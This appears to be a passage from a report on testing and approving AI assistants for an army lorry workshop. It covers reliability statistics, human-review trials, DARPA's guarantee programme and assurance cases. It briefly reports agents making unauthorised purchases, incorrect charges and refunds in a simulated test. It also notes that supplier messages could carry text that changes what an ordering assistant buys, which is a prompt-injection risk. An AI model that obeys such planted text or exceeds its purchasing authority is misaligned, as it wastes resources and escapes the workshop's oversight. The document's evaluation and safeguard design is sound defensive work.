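generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose two models both score 80 percent on 200 questions. The first always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong, so W is 0 and B is 0.16. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, which testers can reduce only by adding questions, not by repeating them. The second has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, so W is 0.16 and B is 0. Running each question ten times reduces its margin of error from 5.5 points to about 1.8.

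NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the method's assumptions held, its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averaging but less uncertain. Question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions proved for the models, so an experienced mechanic may not be able to tell which repair records will cause an assistant to make mistakes.

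The difference between the two 80 percent models matters in a workshop. If an assistant always fails on scanned handwritten notes, staff can send those to a person. If it fails at random, they don't know which answers to check. Princeton researchers made this point to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models. They want testers to measure four things besides accuracy:

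- **Consistency:** whether the system gives the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded requests, altered data and broken connections.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how much damage results.

Agents often coped with technical faults but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which combined the first three measures, improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and newer models may do better. A buyer can still copy the method by running each task five times, as the researchers did, and rewording some of the requests.

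These methods describe a model's performance more accurately, but someone still has to decide whether that performance is good enough. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, left the interpretation of results out of its July guidance on automated evaluations.

### Trials of people and AI together

A benchmark also leaves out the person who reads the answer. A team trial compares people alone, the assistant alone and both together, as in the Pentagon's harness request. Testers assign similar tasks at random, and judges score the results without knowing which group produced them. The studies of RADAR and the Nairobi clinics compared assisted people with people using their usual methods, so such trials are feasible in a laboratory and in ordinary work.

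If the assistant's drafts are wrong with probability e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the good drafts, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

With e at 5 percent, c at 80 percent and s at 1 percent, the final error rate is 1.95 percent. Nearly half of that comes from good drafts that the reviewer spoils. Measuring the assistant alone would give 5 percent, and assuming a perfect reviewer would give zero.

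The catch rate is hard to measure when the assistant makes few errors. Testers can plant known errors in the drafts, as long as they remove any the reviewer misses before anyone acts on the drafts. The planted errors should resemble real ones and appear during ordinary work, since people read more carefully when they know someone is testing them.

Team trials give the most relevant evidence for deployment, but they are slow and their results depend on the people involved. A two-week trial can't show how closely a reviewer will read the AI's output in the sixth month. Success with a reviewer also doesn't justify removing the reviewer. The Princeton researchers say that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable as a helper but inadequate working alone.

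### DARPA's search for mathematical guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover cases that trials miss, because trials only sample a system's behaviour. The Department of Defense presents such formal methods as a complement to physical testing. In June 2024, DARPA asked researchers to extend the idea to generative AI. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) sets three increasingly ambitious goals: predicting performance on specific problems, predicting it on whole classes of problems, and working out which model design suits a given class.

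One of the tools DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly an output can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

Suppose a program estimates brake wear from mileage, and someone proves that its estimate changes by at most 0.001 mm per kilometre. If engineers test it at 100 km intervals, every mileage in the tested range is within 50 km of a test point, so its estimate is within 0.05 mm of the estimate at that point.

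Language is harder because small changes in wording can reverse the meaning. "Replace the brakes" and "do not replace the brakes" differ by two words but require opposite actions. A proof that similarly worded sentences produce similar outputs would not help here. Researchers would need a measure of the distance between sentences that reflects what the words mean for the job.

DARPA's numerical target is also more modest than the word "guarantee" suggests. For specific problems, predictions should come within 5 percent of the test value. A prediction of 94 percent success would meet that target if the true figure were 90 percent, even though the system would fail ten times per hundred instead of six. Meeting the target would not distinguish 99 percent reliability from 99.9 percent, which is the difference that matters in dangerous work.

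The programme was planned to start on 15 January 2025 and run in two 18-month phases, so the first would have ended in July 2026 and the second would end in January 2028. DARPA does not appear to have published results, and its programme page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, describes only the aims. The latest detailed account is *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by the contractor Kitware. Kitware had a $3.7 million contract to build software that would check the mathematicians' predictions on full-scale models, and had produced a workshop paper on documenting such tests. This work advanced the testing tools but did not provide a guarantee that a buyer could use.

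### What an assurance case can do

A decision-maker may have benchmark scores, a team trial, a security review and a supplier's promises. An assurance case organises these into claims, the evidence for each claim and the argument connecting the evidence to the claims. It should also list defeaters, the conditions that would make the argument fail. For a vehicle detector tested only on summer images, snow would be a defeater.

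Writing down an assurance case can expose missing evidence. A manager might feel comfortable because a person checks every draft. Once the case states that "the person will catch most errors", someone has to ask what supports that claim, and may find that nobody has tested it. The evidence then has to come from a trial, because the assurance case can't supply it.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, shows what can happen when nobody fills the gaps in a safety case. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards open or unclassified.

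Someone who doesn't benefit from approval should review the safety case and look for reasons its argument could be wrong. Even a good reviewer will miss some, especially if the system fails in unfamiliar ways.

### A maintenance assistant

The hypothetical example below uses invented numbers to show what an approval would involve. An army workshop maintains one fleet of lorries. Its planners read each lorry's maintenance record, summarise its faults and draw up the weekly repair schedule. The workshop wants a general-purpose assistant to draft the summaries and the schedule.

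The assistant is permitted only to read the fleet's records and the stock list, summarise faults and draft schedules. It keeps no memory between sessions and cannot change a record or contact anyone. A planner checks each draft against the original record before signing it.

To set a baseline, the workshop picks 1,000 past records at random and keeps them from the supplier. Two senior mechanics independently list the safety-critical faults in each record, and a third settles disagreements. For each record, one planner then writes a summary without the assistant, and a different planner writes one with it. At least ten planners take part, so that one careless person can't decide the result.

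Before the trial, the commander decides that fewer than 1 percent of signed summaries may omit or misstate a safety-critical fault. This rate may be tolerable because drivers also inspect their lorries, but it would be far too high if the summary were the last check. The assistant passes if at most four of the 1,000 assisted summaries contain such an error. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass less than 3 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. A trial of 299 summaries with no errors allowed would also support the claim that the rate is below 1 percent, but an assistant with a true rate of 0.2 percent would fail it almost half the time.

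Suppose the assisted planners make 4 errors and the unaided ones make 12. This result supports the claim about the 1 percent limit, but it is not conclusive evidence that the assistant reduces errors. If the assisted and unaided planners never erred on the same record, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time.

The full case has four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
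|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 percent of signed summaries contain a safety-critical error | 4 errors in 1,000 hidden records | The supplier had seen the records, or new records differ from them |
| Planners catch most dangerous errors in drafts | They caught 54 of 60 planted errors during normal work | Planners knew about the test, or now have less time per draft |
| Schedules are no worse than before and take less time | Blind judging of 50 past weeks, then three months of use in half the workshop | Judges recognised the assistant's drafts, or the two halves had different work |
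| The assistant cannot change records or contact anyone | Technical inspection, plus attempts to make it do so | An update gives it a new tool or account |

The 54 catches give a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 96 percent for the planners' catch rate. If 2 percent of drafts contain a dangerous error and the planners catch 90 percent of those, 0.2 percent of signed summaries will still contain one, ignoring any errors the planners add. If the planners grow careless and catch only half, that figure rises to 1 percent, which is the workshop's limit, even though the assistant is no worse.

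Certain changes should trigger a new test:

- If the supplier changes the model or the workshop changes its instructions, the workshop repeats the trial with the 1,000 records and the planted errors.
- If the fleet gains a new type of lorry or the record format changes, the mechanics mark a new sample of those records.
- If planners have to check many more drafts a day, the workshop repeats the planted-error test at the new pace.
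- If the assistant gains memory, a data source or a tool, the workshop reviews all four claims.

It should also audit signed summaries while the system is in service. Auditing 100 summaries a month would be a slow way to find a problem, since at an error rate of 1 percent, 37 percent of monthly audits would find no errors. The audits can help detect a large decline, but they can't replace the tests after a known change.

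### When the assistant can order parts

After some months, a planner might ask for the assistant to order more brake pads, since it already has records of which lorries need them and how many are in stock. The model and the records would be the same, but much of the case would no longer apply.

The claim that the assistant can't contact anyone would now be false. The planners' catch rate would not apply either, because it measures how well they spot a missing fault, not a wrong part number or an order for 400 filters instead of 40. If the assistant sends orders without a signature, nobody can catch its mistakes before the orders go out. The baseline would also be wrong, since the fair comparison is now with the storekeepers who order parts.

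The inputs would also change, because the assistant would read catalogues and messages from suppliers. A message could contain text that changes what the assistant orders. Deliveries would alter the stock list the assistant uses for the next schedule, so one wrong order could cause later mistakes. Success in the original trial is weak evidence that the assistant would handle these risks. The Princeton researchers count unauthorised purchases among the most severe agent failures, and in a simulated customer service test they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations across all the models.

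Some of the evidence would still apply. The marked records would remain a good test of summaries, and the workshop could repeat that test to check that the new tools and instructions had not made the summaries worse. The blind comparison of schedules might also hold if the assistant drafts schedules in the same way.

The workshop could begin testing the ordering with a shadow trial, in which the assistant drafts orders but sends nothing, while the storekeepers place their own. Someone reviews each difference and decides which order was right. At 200 orders a week, about 15 weeks without a serious error would support the claim that the serious error rate is below 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about ten serious errors a year.

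Limiting the assistant's authority can reduce the harm without such a long test. If software outside the model blocks any order over £50 and stops all ordering at £2,000 a week, the workshop knows the most it can spend on wrong orders, whatever the error rate. The spending limit doesn't prevent physical danger, because a cheap brake part can still be the wrong one. The workshop could exclude safety-critical parts from automatic ordering and have storekeepers check those orders. It would also need to test the software that enforces these limits.

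### The cost of restricting uses

If each new request needs a 15-week trial, a general system loses its main advantage, and the workshop may as well buy separate programs. Staff may also ignore the restrictions and paste records into an unapproved chatbot. The workshop would then lose the benefit of control and have no log of what went wrong.

Testing takes a lot of staff time. If two mechanics mark each of the 1,000 records and each needs 15 minutes per record, the marking takes 500 hours. An assistant that saves 20 hours a week would need 25 weeks to save that much time, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

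But much of that work is needed only once. The workshop can keep the marked records secret and reuse them to test the next model. If a planner needs five minutes to check each assisted draft, repeating the test takes about 83 hours, plus scoring time. Instead of running a separate trial for every request, the workshop could approve a class of low-risk uses, such as any internal draft that a planner can check against its source before anyone acts on it. A planner could then ask for a training note or a comparison of two repair manuals without waiting for permission. Sending an order or changing a record would still need its own evidence.

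The rule would still delay some useful orders. The assistant might see a supplier's recall notice before anyone else and be able to order ten replacement parts, but it would have to wait for a storekeeper. If such delays often cost more than the errors they prevent, the workshop has a good reason to pay for the ordering trial. It can estimate both costs from the shadow trial by recording how many days the assistant's orders would have saved and what its mistakes would have cost.
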